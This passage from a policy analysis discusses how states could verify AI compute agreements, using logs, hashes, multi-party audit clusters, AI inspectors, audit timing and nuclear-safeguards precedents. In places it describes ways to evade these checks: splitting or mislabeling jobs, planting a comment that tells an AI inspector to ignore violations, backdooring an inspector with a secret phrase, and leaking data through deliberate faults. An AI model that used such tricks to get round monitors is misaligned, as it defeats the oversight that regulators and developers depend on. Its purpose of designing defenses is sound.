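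Larger units are easier to understand but more likely to contain both safety and capabilities work. Suppose a project spent 3,000 of its 10,000 accelerator-hours on a real safety question. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, the auditor would count anything that helps capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. The developer could exclude only the hours with no significant effect on capabilities, and would have to show which hours those were. This gives developers a useful incentive to keep safety projects separate from the start.

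Dean and Larsen's plan to publish descriptions of about 30 randomly drawn non-capabilities projects would add reviewers, because any outside expert could object to a label. The draw helps only if readers recognize a misclassified project when they see it. If a project uses 10% of the category's compute, one disclosure has a 96% chance of exposing it if readers always recognize it, and a 79% chance if they recognize it half the time. Smaller projects can go unexposed for longer. In Dean and Larsen's example of pacing, non-capabilities R&D takes 11% of all compute. At the invented site, a project using 1% of that share would use 2,640 accelerator-hours a day, slightly less than job 60518 used. After eight weeks and four disclosures, the project would have a 70% chance of having been drawn, but only a 45% chance of having been exposed if readers recognized it half the time.

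Those odds also apply only if the company describes whole projects. If it listed the five agents' work as five projects, each description would be accurate, and readers would have even less information than someone with the transcripts.

### Whether the result is used again

A correct label for the purpose of research can become wrong within a few months. Suppose that in its first 14 days R5 builds a safety evaluation of 2,000 difficult programming tasks, each with a program that grades the answer. Developers want to know whether a model can do long projects unsupervised, because such a model could cause more damage. The evaluation is real safety work, and every expert who reads the transcript agrees.

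Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, needs tasks and automatic grades, just as an evaluation does. In June the developer uses the unchanged evaluation to train R6, so R5's work from March is now making a new model more capable.

If reviewers in March had counted the evaluation as capabilities research because someone might train on it, they would have had to count a great many automatically graded tests the same way, and Rule B would then have stopped a developer from using its best model to write them. It might be better to accept the safety label on condition that nobody trains on the evaluation, and then check later training runs for it.

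Customer conversations raise the same problem on a larger scale. When a customer asks R5 for help with a spreadsheet, the computation serves the customer. If the developer later trains R6 on the conversation, the same computation also produced training data. Dean and Larsen put this compute in a separate "trained on" category, which also covers conversations that the company paraphrases before training on them. In their example without pacing, the category makes up 2% of all compute, and adding it to the capabilities share raises that share from 64% to 66%.

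At the invented site, 2% would be 48,000 accelerator-hours a day, a tenth of what Rule A allows. The developer may not know in March which conversations it will want to train on in June. If it used all 480,000 hours each day in March, a decision in June to use those conversations could raise each day's total to 528,000 and retroactively put the developer in breach. Counting the hours on the day the training run uses the conversations would be more practical, because the developer can still check how much of its allowance is left. The June entry should then refer back to the March entries, since editing the old ones would break the hash chain.

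### Following a result to its use

The most reliable way to check for later use is to start with a training run and work backward. For R6, an auditor would proceed as follows:

1. The entry for R6's training run lists its code and datasets, and the auditor takes the hash of each file.
2. The auditor searches earlier entries for the job that produced each file.
3. One file turns out to come from job 60518, whose pointer leads to run 7731 and to R5.
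4. The auditor compares this use with the declared purpose. A file from a job labeled as safety research has helped to train a more capable model.

Dean and Larsen's R&D entries list the code and datasets that go into a job but have no field for the files it produces. A developer would have to record hashes of those files too, or the second step would fail. The first step also has to cover graded tasks, because a developer can use them as a training environment without listing them as a dataset.

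Comparing hashes finds only exact copies. If R5's 2,000 tasks are reworded or even reformatted before training, every hash changes. The auditor would then need to compare the contents or trace the rewriting job from its input to its output. Tracing the job is better if the log is complete, as this argument assumes, because any rewriting by an agent or a script must have its own entry.

Some research results influence training without entering it as a file. An employee might read R5's safety report, notice that one data mixture worked unusually well, and choose the same mixture for R6. That choice would look like any other in R6's code. If an agent had read the report instead, the agent's prompt would contain the text, and an auditor could find the connection. Automated research may be easier to trace than human research in this respect.

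Tracing can also link too many projects to capabilities research. Almost every training run uses shared software to load data, schedule jobs and multiply matrices, and hundreds of projects may have improved that software. If any such improvement made a project capabilities research, hardly any project would fall outside the category. The agreement would need a cutoff, which could count only files that supply data, rewards or weights to a training run and leave general software to a separate rule. The faster matrix routine would then fall under that rule, even though it may help R6 more than any one dataset does.

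### Rules about facts instead of purposes

Zhao and colleagues consider some rules out of reach even for an auditor with every record. Their example is a policy that an agent "discloses no identifying information", which depends on what the words in a message mean. A ban on capabilities research has the same weakness. States could replace it with rules about events that a log can settle, such as these:

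| Rule | What the verifier must establish | What the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20% of compute for capabilities research (Rule A) | Hours and purpose of the workloads | Depends on disputed labels |
| All compute serves outside customers | That each computation answers an outside request | Forbids internal safety research; customers may be doing capabilities research |
| R5 may not launch jobs for its first 14 days | Which model made each launch_job call | Forbids R5's safety experiments; R5 can still advise a person or another model |
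| Nothing R5 produces in its first 14 days may ever enter a training run | Where each training file came from | Misses ideas that people carry over; forbids some harmless uses |

The second rule resembles the simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could pause improvements in frontier models by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference, which they consider relatively simple to enforce. The second rule needs the word "outside" because running R5 as a research agent is also inference.

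The third rule would settle the case of job 60518 immediately. R5 launched the job when it was nine days old, so the developer broke the rule, whatever the job was for. The rule would also stop R5 from running safety experiments that need its abilities, which may be some of the most useful ones. A two-week delay seems tolerable because it removes the argument over purpose, but a year-long delay would be much harder to defend.

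The fourth rule deals with the reused evaluation. Under Rule B as written, the developer could reasonably argue in June that R5 had been doing safety work in March. If the rule instead forbids the later use, the breach occurs when the file enters R6's training run, and the auditor can judge an event that has happened rather than predict one. The rule could still miss paraphrased files, so the agreement would have to define "produces" to include whatever an agent or script makes from R5's output.

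Factual rules still require judgment, because negotiators must decide which facts are good enough signs of dangerous research. But they decide this once, before any case arises, while a rule about purpose requires auditors to decide it again for each project. Classification could still work for a limit on totals, like Rule A, if everyone accepts a margin for error. For a ban on particular acts, like Rule B, the third and fourth rules together look much easier to verify.

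Plan A, by contrast, does not require negotiators to classify research in advance. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes its central mechanism, in which the United States and China let each other see all AI research, discuss whatever worries them, and perhaps agree to ban it. Roughly speaking, anyone could see what any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments.

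If developers had to publish their research results, a developer would gain less by mislabeling an experiment, because its rivals would get the results too. Experts from both sides could also judge an experiment by its findings, which are better evidence of its effect than a purpose field. They would see some findings only after the work was done, so transparency alone could not enforce a 14-day wait. Developers would also have to publish the kind of information that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment because it could help Anthropic's competitors.

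## Keeping trade and military secrets from the verifier

The research transparency that Cotra describes would leave rivals with fewer secrets to protect. Without that transparency, an agreement has to let a verifier test records it is not allowed to read. Harack calls this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that would show compliance may also make a state less secure.

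### What the logs would give away

Agent logs are unusually revealing because agents need access to so much information. For its research, R5 may read training code, earlier results and customers' conversations, all of which can end up in a prompt. The table lists secrets that could appear in such a log, or in the data a verifier would need to check it. The sizes are invented, and the times assume a hidden channel that carries 1,000 bits a second.

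| Secret | Size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| R5's weights | 1 terabyte | About 250 years |
| A customer's draft contract | 50,000 bytes | Under 7 minutes |
| train.py, the script for job 60518 | 20,000 bytes | Under 3 minutes |
| A paragraph explaining a better training method | 1,000 bytes | 8 seconds |
| A security flaw that R5 found in the site's software | 1,000 bytes | 8 seconds |
| The coordinates of a military target | 20 bytes | Under a second |

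Model weights are the easiest of these secrets to protect because they are so large, and a tenth of them is of little use to a thief. A research method is harder to protect because it is short, survives being summarized, and may appear in thousands of prompts and scripts. A rival may not even need a description of the method, since learning that a certain experiment worked at scale could save it months of its own trials.

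*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from MIRI, the research institute where Cankaya works, covers developers that smuggle data past the network taps, and it tolerates hidden channels of a few thousand bits a second. A verifier trying to steal ideas needs far less data, and Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits from the auditing equipment could matter.

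### A room that both sides guard

Outside the data center, the verifier holds only the hashes that the taps send. When the verifier challenges a hash, the developer opens the matching record in the auditing environment. Cankaya would put this environment inside the developer's own data center, so that confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The environment might fill only three server racks, few enough to guard far more strictly than the rest of the site.

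The environment contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier, and one by a third party. They come from different suppliers and run different software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Every cluster receives the same inputs, and no result leaves until all of them agree. The verifier relies on its own cluster for an honest verdict, and the developer relies on its own to confirm that the outgoing message contains only the verdict.

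Baker and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement in which the verifier supplies and secures all the computers, while the developer controls the room around them. The developer can block radio signals with a metal enclosure, supervise what appears on the screens, and check departing staff for storage devices. Somebody could still bribe a guard, but developers already run that risk in their own data centers.

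Ordinary walls would not stop secrets from leaking out by radio. MIRI cites an experiment in which standard memory chips sent 100,000 bits a second by radio through 15 centimeters of concrete, which is fast enough to leak the training script train.py in under two seconds.

A separate environment at every site keeps the data local, but secrets could leak from each one. Harack instead proposes a data center that both sides have verified, which could run confidential checks for many sites. It would be easier to guard than many separate environments, but developers would have to send their secrets there, and one breach could expose several developers' secrets.

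### One challenge, from hash to verdict

Suppose state A challenges the hash that covers R5's reply of 9 March, the one that launched job 60518. The developer's manifest attributes the reply to R5 and labels the work safety research. In Cankaya's design, the challenge would go as follows:

1. State A sends the hash into the environment over a one-way fiber. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The developer watches for light traveling the wrong way.
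2. The developer supplies the traffic behind the hash, the manifest entries, and the settings needed to rerun the reply.
3. Each cluster hashes the traffic itself, reassembles the reply and compares it with the manifest.
4. Each cluster reruns the reply from R5's weights.
5. Each cluster checks the reply against the rules of the agreement.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts.
7. If they agree, the verdict leaves through the same kind of relay and splitters that carry the taps' hashes.

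If the reply passes, state A gets back only the hash it sent. If the reply breaks a rule, the verdict points to the hash of the offending data. State A would then know that a record from 9 March broke Rule B, but not what R5 was training.

The challenge can also end early if the data are missing or do not match the hash, or if the rerun gives a different reply. If the clusters' results differ, no verdict is released and an investigation begins.

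Requiring the clusters to agree gives the developer a way to stall. Suppose state A's cluster and the third party's both find a breach, but the developer's cluster reports a pass. State A then learns only that the clusters disagreed, which a software bug could also explain. Cankaya's design doesn't cover the investigation that would follow, but Baker and colleagues suggest steps for handling ambiguous findings in general. The verifier could ask for an explanation, then sample the suspicious area more heavily, then have the tests release more information. After that, more people could read the records, starting with the developer's own staff. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off its AI clusters until the matter is settled. Under this procedure, a developer that kept blocking verdicts would reveal more than one that let them through.

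### Leaking a secret through deliberate faults

State A's cluster reads the developer's secrets in plain form. It cannot add anything to the verdict, but it can prevent one from being issued. Suppose state A has secretly programmed its cluster to check whether the developer trains its models mostly on AI-written text. If so, the cluster reports a wrong result, the clusters' results don't match, and no verdict arrives. Otherwise, the cluster behaves normally. State A learns one bit from whether it receives a verdict.

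Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree on a budget for faults, beyond which they become suspicious. He counts one bit per fault, but state A may learn more because it also sees which challenge failed. With 3,200 challenges a day, the position of a single failure can encode 11.6 bits. If the budget allows up to three faults a day, the number of possible patterns is

C(3200, 0) + C(3200, 1) + C(3200, 2) + C(3200, 3) ≈ 5.5 billion,

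where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* challenges out of *n*. That is enough to encode about 32 bits a day, or nearly 1,500 bytes a year. The paragraph about the training method would fit with room to spare.

Releasing one combined verdict for each day's challenges would greatly shrink this channel. With a budget of three failed days a year, the pattern of failures could carry only about 23 bits a year. The environment could still release the hash of a confirmed breach, because state A's cluster cannot report a breach unless the others agree. But state A would wait up to a day for each result, and a single genuine malfunction would hold up 3,200 results instead of one.

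### How information barriers fared with warheads

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Radiation measurements can help confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, but detailed measurements can also reveal how the weapon is built. An information barrier is equipment that analyzes the measurement out of the inspector's sight and shows only the conclusion. Cankaya cites two examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can fully inspect, and gives a go or no-go answer. TRIS uses custom hardware to perform one logical operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

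Both show that a machine can handle a secret measurement and release almost nothing, but they did not settle whether rivals can trust the machine. Cankaya quotes a review that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities, which helps explain why both sides have trusted only extremely simple chips. This record supports releasing a minimal verdict, but it counts against relying on one box that both sides must trust. The three clusters try to avoid that requirement.

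An auditing environment also has a much harder task than a warhead barrier, which applies one fixed test to one kind of measurement. The environment has to reassemble network traffic, rerun large models, and accept new software when the rules change. Cankaya acknowledges that this complexity gives attackers more potential weaknesses to exploit. For Rule B, the environment would also have to assess the purpose of research.

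### AI inspectors that forget

Baker and colleagues compare three ways to examine secret records. Fixed software applies only the tests its programmers thought of in advance. People can follow up on a suspicion, but they remember what they have read, so the developer might insist on isolating them physically. AI agents can also follow up on a suspicion, and the operator can erase their memory afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists AI review of secret code as an option, but considers it viable only if the AI is competent, trustworthy and robust against adversaries.

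*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) presents a prototype AI inspector that can list, read and search the prover's files. It is designed to run in a secure enclave. The verifier sends the inspector questions, which it may answer only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks any other output. The prover hashes every file before the session starts, so it cannot alter a file in response to the questions. The inspector keeps nothing from one session to the next.

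If each question has four possible answers, an answer reveals at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions leaks at most 80 bits. That is too little to reveal a 256-bit encryption key, although four sessions would be enough. The limit also doesn't account for how valuable the information is. An answer about whether a developer's newest training method beat its old one counts as only two bits, but it could redirect a rival's research program. A treaty should therefore specify the questions as well as their number. For Rule B, the only question might be whether a given project was capabilities research as the agreement defines it.

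Fixing the questions in advance makes it harder for the verifier to follow up on answers. In Rowstron's prototype, the verifier's software chose each question based on earlier answers, and complex queries about his own code took between 5 and 10 questions. Under a treaty, this back-and-forth would have to happen inside the auditing environment, and only the final answer could leave.

Rowstron tested the prototype on 21 published research codebases, asking whether each matched the paper that described it. When he swapped in the wrong papers, the system correctly reported a mismatch every time. It also detected that his own code lacked a feature described in his draft paper. The system was less consistent on matters of judgment. Of its 63 answers to three questions about the code's completeness, quality and cryptography, 18 changed when the paper was swapped, even though the code stayed the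 same. Deciding whether a project is capabilities research also takes judgment, and inspectors this inconsistent would often disagree about it. The test provides little evidence about secrecy, because Rowstron emulated the enclave and sent file contents to an outside model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

The developer might try to manipulate the inspector, for example by hiding a comment in train.py that tells it to ignore violations. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text out without weakening the audit, and relies on deterrence instead. Both the prover and the inspector sign a hash chain of everything the inspector reads, so a successful trick leaves permanent evidence. That may deter a company that a court could order to open its records. It is less of a threat to a state, because the detailed report is encrypted so that only the prover can read it. Against a state, Cankaya's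 approach of rechecking old records with newer software looks more useful, since a trick would also have to fool future inspectors.

The developer has to worry that the inspector works for the verifier. The answer filter and the fault budget limit what the inspector can pass on. Erasing the inspector helps only if no data survives anywhere in the hardware, so state A could probably never take its machines home and would have to check them for tampering on site.

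Both sides also have to consider who trained the inspector, because its maker could have taught it to react to a secret phrase. If each cluster runs a different model, no single maker controls the result, but the models will disagree about borderline projects, and every disagreement blocks a verdict. Running the same model on all three clusters would produce agreement more often, but one planted sentence could fool them all. The two sides could compromise by using different models and letting two of the three decide matters of judgment, while still requiring all three clusters to agree on reruns. Both sides would then depend heavily on the third party.

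### Customers promised that nobody keeps their data

Some AI companies offer customers zero data retention. A challenge to such a customer's traffic would fail because the developer cannot produce deleted data. If these customers used a tenth of the customer-serving compute at the hypothetical site, the verifier could not check 108,000 accelerator-hours a day, or 4.5% of the total.

Baker and colleagues list five ways to reduce the conflict, which an agreement could combine:

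- accept the word of customers with small amounts of data, and check the identities of a sample of them;
- let larger customers store their own records and supply them on request;
- keep the data for only a few days;
- store the data securely, perhaps in the customer's own country;
- keep only a small sample, which the verifier picks from the hashes without seeing the contents.

Combining the last option with a short storage period looks best for most customers. If they sent 10 million requests a day and state A picked 1,000, the developer would keep one in 10,000 for a few days and delete the rest. State A should pick only after the replies are finished and hashed, because a developer that knew the selection in advance could handle those requests differently.

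The developer would still have to change its promise from never keeping a customer's data to rarely keeping it, and some customers may be legally unable to accept that. If doubts about R5 arose two years later, no one could check the deleted conversations to see whether the developer had broken the agreement. Letting a hospital keep its own records would avoid changing the promise, but the developer could then fail a challenge because the hospital had lost a file.

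### Military computing

Harack assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties might have to cover even very sensitive uses. Suppose the armed forces use 15,000 of the invented site's 100,000 accelerators. An agreement could treat them in three ways:

| Option | What the verifier can check | Main cost to the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt them | Only the other 85,000 | Nobody knows what 15% of the site is doing |
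| Monitor them under stricter secrecy | Which models ran and for how long | Slower and less informative verdicts |
| Move them to a separate declared site | How many chips are there | The rival learns where they are, but not what they do |

An exemption is the easiest option to negotiate. If 15,000 accelerators were exempt, Rule A would allow 17,000 of the others to do capabilities research. If the exempt ones did it too, the true share would be 32% of the site instead of 20%. The agreement could count every exempt accelerator as capabilities research, but the developer could then use only 5,000 others for it. Rule B would not apply to the exempt part, so R5 could start work there on its first day.

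Under stricter secrecy, the environment might issue one verdict a month and use fixed software instead of an AI inspector. The site could also send dummy traffic so that a sudden rise in the number of hashes did not reveal an operation in preparation. But a monthly verdict could arrive after R5's 14 days were over, and fixed software could not judge the purpose of R5's work. The armed forces might still refuse because a single bit could reveal whether an attack was planned, even though leaking the coordinates in the first table would take about seven years at 23 bits a year.

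Doing military AI work at separate sites would keep military secrets out of ordinary audits. Harack's list of best practices includes keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. The developer could then no longer refuse a challenge at the main site by saying that the record was military. But the armed forces would have to disclose the location and size of the military site, which would be a valuable target, and the verifier would still know only the upper limit of what the 15,000 chips could be doing.

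For Rule A, a separate site with a fixed number of chips seems the best of the three, provided those chips count against the country's allowance. Rule B is harder because a single job can break it. States could settle for a narrower rule that bars models less than 14 days old from the military site. Inspectors could enforce this at the entrance by looking for data deliveries large enough to contain a model, without seeing any of the work inside.

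## Delayed audit and live verification

A verdict that arrives after R5's 14 days are over can no longer keep R5 out of capabilities research during them. Whether the verdict is still useful depends on what the developer has gained by then and whether anyone can take it away. Four intervals determine how late the verifier's answer comes:

1. from the action to the commitment, when the verifier receives a hash that fixes the record;
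2. from the commitment to the check, when somebody examines the record;
3. from the check to an agreed finding about what happened;
4. from the finding to a response, such as a penalty or a shutdown.

An agreement can prevent a lasting advantage only if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ < *T*,

where *T* is the time a violator needs to gain an advantage that nobody can undo. Nuclear inspectors reason similarly when they time their checks by how long it takes to turn material into a bomb.

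Suppose the developer hands over a hash every hour and the verifier draws its sample every two weeks, starting on 15 March. If job 60518 is in the sample, the case might go like this (the lengths of the check, the dispute and the response are invented):

| Interval | What happens | Time | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action to commitment | The next hourly hash covers the launch | 38 minutes | 9 March |
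| Commitment to check | The record waits for the draw, then the verifier replays it | 9 days | 18 March |
| Check to agreed finding | The two sides argue about the job's purpose | 21 days | 8 April |
| Finding to response | Governments decide on a penalty | 14 days | 22 April |

The total is 44 days. A job launched on the first day of an audit period would wait two weeks for the draw, which raises the total to 52 days. The dispute and the response take up 35 of those days.

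Real assessments suggest 21 days is optimistic. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). That task was broader than judging one job, but Anthropic was cooperating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out 113 days after the 15 July date of the models it assessed. METR agreed catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July.

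The third interval is also hard to shorten because faults are ambiguous. Cankaya points out that a failed hash does not show whether the developer cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. False alarms would soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would make cheating safer. Cankaya wants both sides to learn the system's typical false alarms through testing, and to agree in advance on an investigation process that always attributes a fault to either error or malice.

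### The case for checking later

Cankaya's general principle is to capture everything now and challenge random samples later. Only the first interval then has to be short. The check can wait for better tools, so a forger would have to make false records that also pass checks nobody has invented yet. For example, Anthropic's proof system FlashProve cannot yet handle an agent's long prompts, but if a later version can, state A could demand a proof of a reply that R5 gave in March 2027.

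Waiting would also make it easier to judge purpose. A year later, state A's classifier may no longer be weaker than R5, and state A could see whether the files from job 60518 had helped train R6.

Delaying an audit would also reduce the damage if secrets leaked from the auditing environment. A training method that could save a rival months of work in March 2027, for example, may be common knowledge by 2029.

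### Results that nobody can take back

Even if a verifier makes a developer delete a model, researchers still know what they learned from training it. If job 60518 revealed a better data mixture, other agents could have run hundreds of experiments based on it by 22 April. It would then be hard to tell which of the developer's later results depended on the breach.

Automated research may also finish before an audit begins. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Both groups had about 5 to 7 days. Two projects of that length would fit between one draw and the next.

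IFP also considers the more extreme possibility that fully automated research might produce, every week or even every day, a jump in abilities as large as the one Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought in cybersecurity. An auditor who opened the records every two weeks might then not discover a forbidden advance until several more had built on it.

Delay therefore improves the evidence but weakens prevention. It suits rules whose breaches a later penalty can largely reverse.

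### Both rules under a two-week audit

Rule A is one of these, because it limits an amount. Suppose the developer uses 624,000 accelerator-hours a day for capabilities research instead of the permitted 480,000. After 52 days the excess is about 7.5 million hours, or 16 days' allowance. The response could be a 16-day ban on capabilities research at the site, or half the allowance for a month. The developer would have had some results early, but its total research compute would return to the agreed level. If progress rises no faster than compute, the developer's head start would be at most about 16 days of research at the permitted rate. Disclosure every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest, therefore looks frequent enough for a rule like this at the present pace of research.

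Rule B is much harder to enforce this way. Job 60518 ended six hours after it began, and R5 became free to do capabilities research on 15 March. A response on 22 April would come 38 days too late to enforce the wait. The verifier could still bar R5 from research for another month and forbid any use of the job's files. These penalties might cancel the gain from a single job.

A verifier that audits less often must still draw as many samples in total. If it drew 3,200 accelerator-hours for the whole two weeks instead of for each day, its chance of including job 60518 would fall from 98% to about 25%.

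Longer waits are easier to enforce. With a 90-day wait and a total delay of 52 days, the verifier could respond before the wait ended to any breach that occurred in the first 38 days. With a 60-day wait, it could do so only for breaches in the first eight days.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Rule B resembles a real commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He suggested that companies initially wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to enhance future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Amodei said the company might lengthen this period, and that even a limited wait would stop a new model from immediately starting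 work on the next generation.

Lifland modeled how much a wait would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait that applied throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions. Those for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

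The estimates also roughly indicate what a developer would gain by ignoring the wait. Most of that gain would build up over many models, so a two-week audit could expose repeated cheating before the developer had received the full benefit.

As under Rule B, an auditor checking Anthropic's commitment would need an account of all compute and a record of the jobs that the model's agents launched. The auditor would also need:

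- **Hashes of the model's checkpoints, with dates.** Otherwise the company could declare a model finished, let the 14 days pass while it kept training, and then use the improved version. One of Cankaya's example rules would require developers to commit every checkpoint to an independent body without revealing it.
- **Results of capability tests.** These would help decide whether a model is new and capable enough for the wait to apply, or is only a minor update.
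- **The weights behind each internal request.** The record must also cover copies that the company has trained further, since their hashes would differ.

The evaluators Anthropic has given employee-like access could examine such records during the 14 days. A rival state would need the hashes and checks described in the earlier sections.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another expected a whistleblower to expose a fake pause. An auditor could use a complete scheduler log to confirm that no large run started before January, but not that the company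 would otherwise have started one in November, unless the company had committed to its schedule beforehand. A 14-day wait is easier to verify because the auditor doesn't need to know what the company would have done without it.

### How fast research is moving

The time available for an audit depends on the speed of research, and the evidence on that speed is mixed. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled, though according to Lorica this applies to well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

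Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the lab's own AI progress. On 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and had contributed to a faster launch schedule (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). These claims do not necessarily conflict, because a lab can release models more often without its capabilities growing faster. The pace may also have changed after the report came out.

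About 88% of the lab's code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions, which suggests people limit the pace. But the share of changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, so an agreement should not assume today's pace will last. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, an average of 12 days apart. If each launch had triggered a 14-day wait, the waits would have overlapped, and a verifier would have needed a list of restricted models for each day.

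To see how speed affects the tolerable delay, suppose a lead worth 90 days of research at the earlier pace could not be undone. Nobody knows the real figure, but Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose too that the violator advances at full speed while everyone else stands still. If research runs *s* times as fast as before, then

*T* = 90/*s* days.

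This gives 90 days at the earlier pace, 45 days at twice the pace and 9 days at ten times the pace. The 52-day process is fast enough only if *s* is below about 1.7. METR's main estimate is 2, though its estimate with other companies' models is 1.4.

The formula is too strict if the other parties keep making progress, as Rule A allows, and too generous if an early lead speeds up the violator's later research.

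Weekly audits would cut the total from 52 days to 45, which leaves no margin if research is twice as fast. If research is ten times as fast, even an instant check would be too late, because the dispute and the response alone take 35 days.

### Live alarms with later examination

A verifier can monitor a few simple signals live and audit the full records later. If a network tap stops sending hashes, the verifier should notice at once. Radio sensors, sound sensors and a current probe on a chip can also raise live alarms.

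A small program in the auditing environment could also compare the weights of the model that launched each job with a list of models still in their waiting period. It would have caught R5 on 9 March. This check could enforce a rule that R5 may not launch jobs in its first 14 days, but not Rule B as written, because the program could not determine whether the job was safety research.

Since many alarms will be faults, the first response should disrupt little work and be easy to reverse. Freezing the 512 accelerators of job 60518 for a day would lose 12,288 accelerator-hours, about 0.5% of the site's daily capacity. The investigation could then take weeks without the developer benefiting from the job in the meantime.

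The next table compares three arrangements, using the same 90-day lead. The second has a rule about facts and a penalty fixed in advance, so the finding and the response each take one day. The third allows one day to confirm an alarm and one day to freeze the job.

| Arrangement | Worst case | Earlier pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week audit, disputed purpose | 52 days | In time | 7 days late | 43 days late |
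| Two-week audit, factual rule, fixed penalty | 19 days | In time | In time | 10 days late |
| Live alarm and freeze | 2 days | In time | In time | In time |

Agreeing on clear rules and penalties in advance therefore saves more time than auditing faster. The last row assumes that the alarm detects the breach, which is doubtful for a small experiment that resembles permitted work.

### Approval before a model or job may run

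When a system needs approval, the check happens before the action. One of Cankaya's example rules requires every AI system to be on an approved list before anyone uses it, even inside the company. Under an agreement like Rule B, R5 could be added to the list for customer service on 1 March and for capabilities research on 15 March. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous training and internal use, as well as public releases, through a well-defined administrative process. Lifland agrees they should have this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments.

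New models are rare enough to approve one at a time, but jobs are much more numerous, so an agreement would need a size threshold for them. The site logs 528,000 accelerator-hours a day of jobs other than agents and customer service, so at most 528 of these jobs a day would need approval if the threshold were 1,000 accelerator-hours. Job 60518 would need approval, but the developer could avoid this by splitting it into four jobs of 768 hours each. The threshold should therefore apply to whole projects, though it would still miss small experiments.

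Requiring approval before a job starts would also let a rival state obstruct research by reviewing jobs slowly. Allowing jobs to start after a deadline would limit this, but an overloaded reviewer might then let dangerous jobs through unreviewed. The reviewer would also see a project's plans before the project had any results, when the plans could be most useful to a competitor. Any review of individual jobs would have to take place inside the auditing environment.

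A developer could still run an unapproved job on a machine that bypasses the approval system, so the auditor must account for all compute, as Lifland notes. For Rule B, the best combination seems to be approval for each new model, a live alarm for job launches, and later audits for unapproved jobs. Such an audit could settle most cases quickly, because running a job without approval is a breach whatever the job was for.

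## What IAEA unattended monitoring teaches

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not secretly divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, are the closest working precedent for monitoring a data center whose owner may want to cheat. The IAEA can't keep an inspector at every reactor and storage pond, so it installs equipment that works unattended. Its inspectors combine quick alarms with slower examination of records.

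### Cameras, detectors and seals

Safeguards start with a state declaring its nuclear material and inspectors counting it, weighing it and measuring its radiation. Cameras, seals and other devices then maintain what the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) calls continuity of knowledge. The agency has continuity of knowledge about an item as long as it can show that nobody has opened, swapped or moved the item unnoticed since the last measurement. For example, an inspector might measure a drum of plutonium, seal it and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact six months later and the pictures show nothing unusual, the old measurement still holds. ESARDA (2021), the European association for safeguards research, lists reducing the need for re-measurement among the purposes of such devices.

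The cameras take still pictures because, the IAEA says, these use less battery power than film and are easier to analyze. Software picks out the pictures that show movement. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), the interval between pictures must be much shorter than the time the fastest possible removal would take. A moving item should appear in at least two pictures so inspectors can see which way it went. In 2011 the agency had about 1,000 cameras at 170 sites.

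Cameras cannot detect radiation, so the agency also places detectors along the routes that fuel takes. Their readings show whether a passing object is fresh fuel, spent fuel or something else. Canadian-designed reactors refuel while running, which keeps inspectors away from the fuel until it reaches the storage pond. According to Whitlock, fuel counters therefore became part of the standard plant design, starting in the late 1970s. At some enrichment plants, a monitor gives inspectors only a go or no-go result, much as the information barriers do for warheads.

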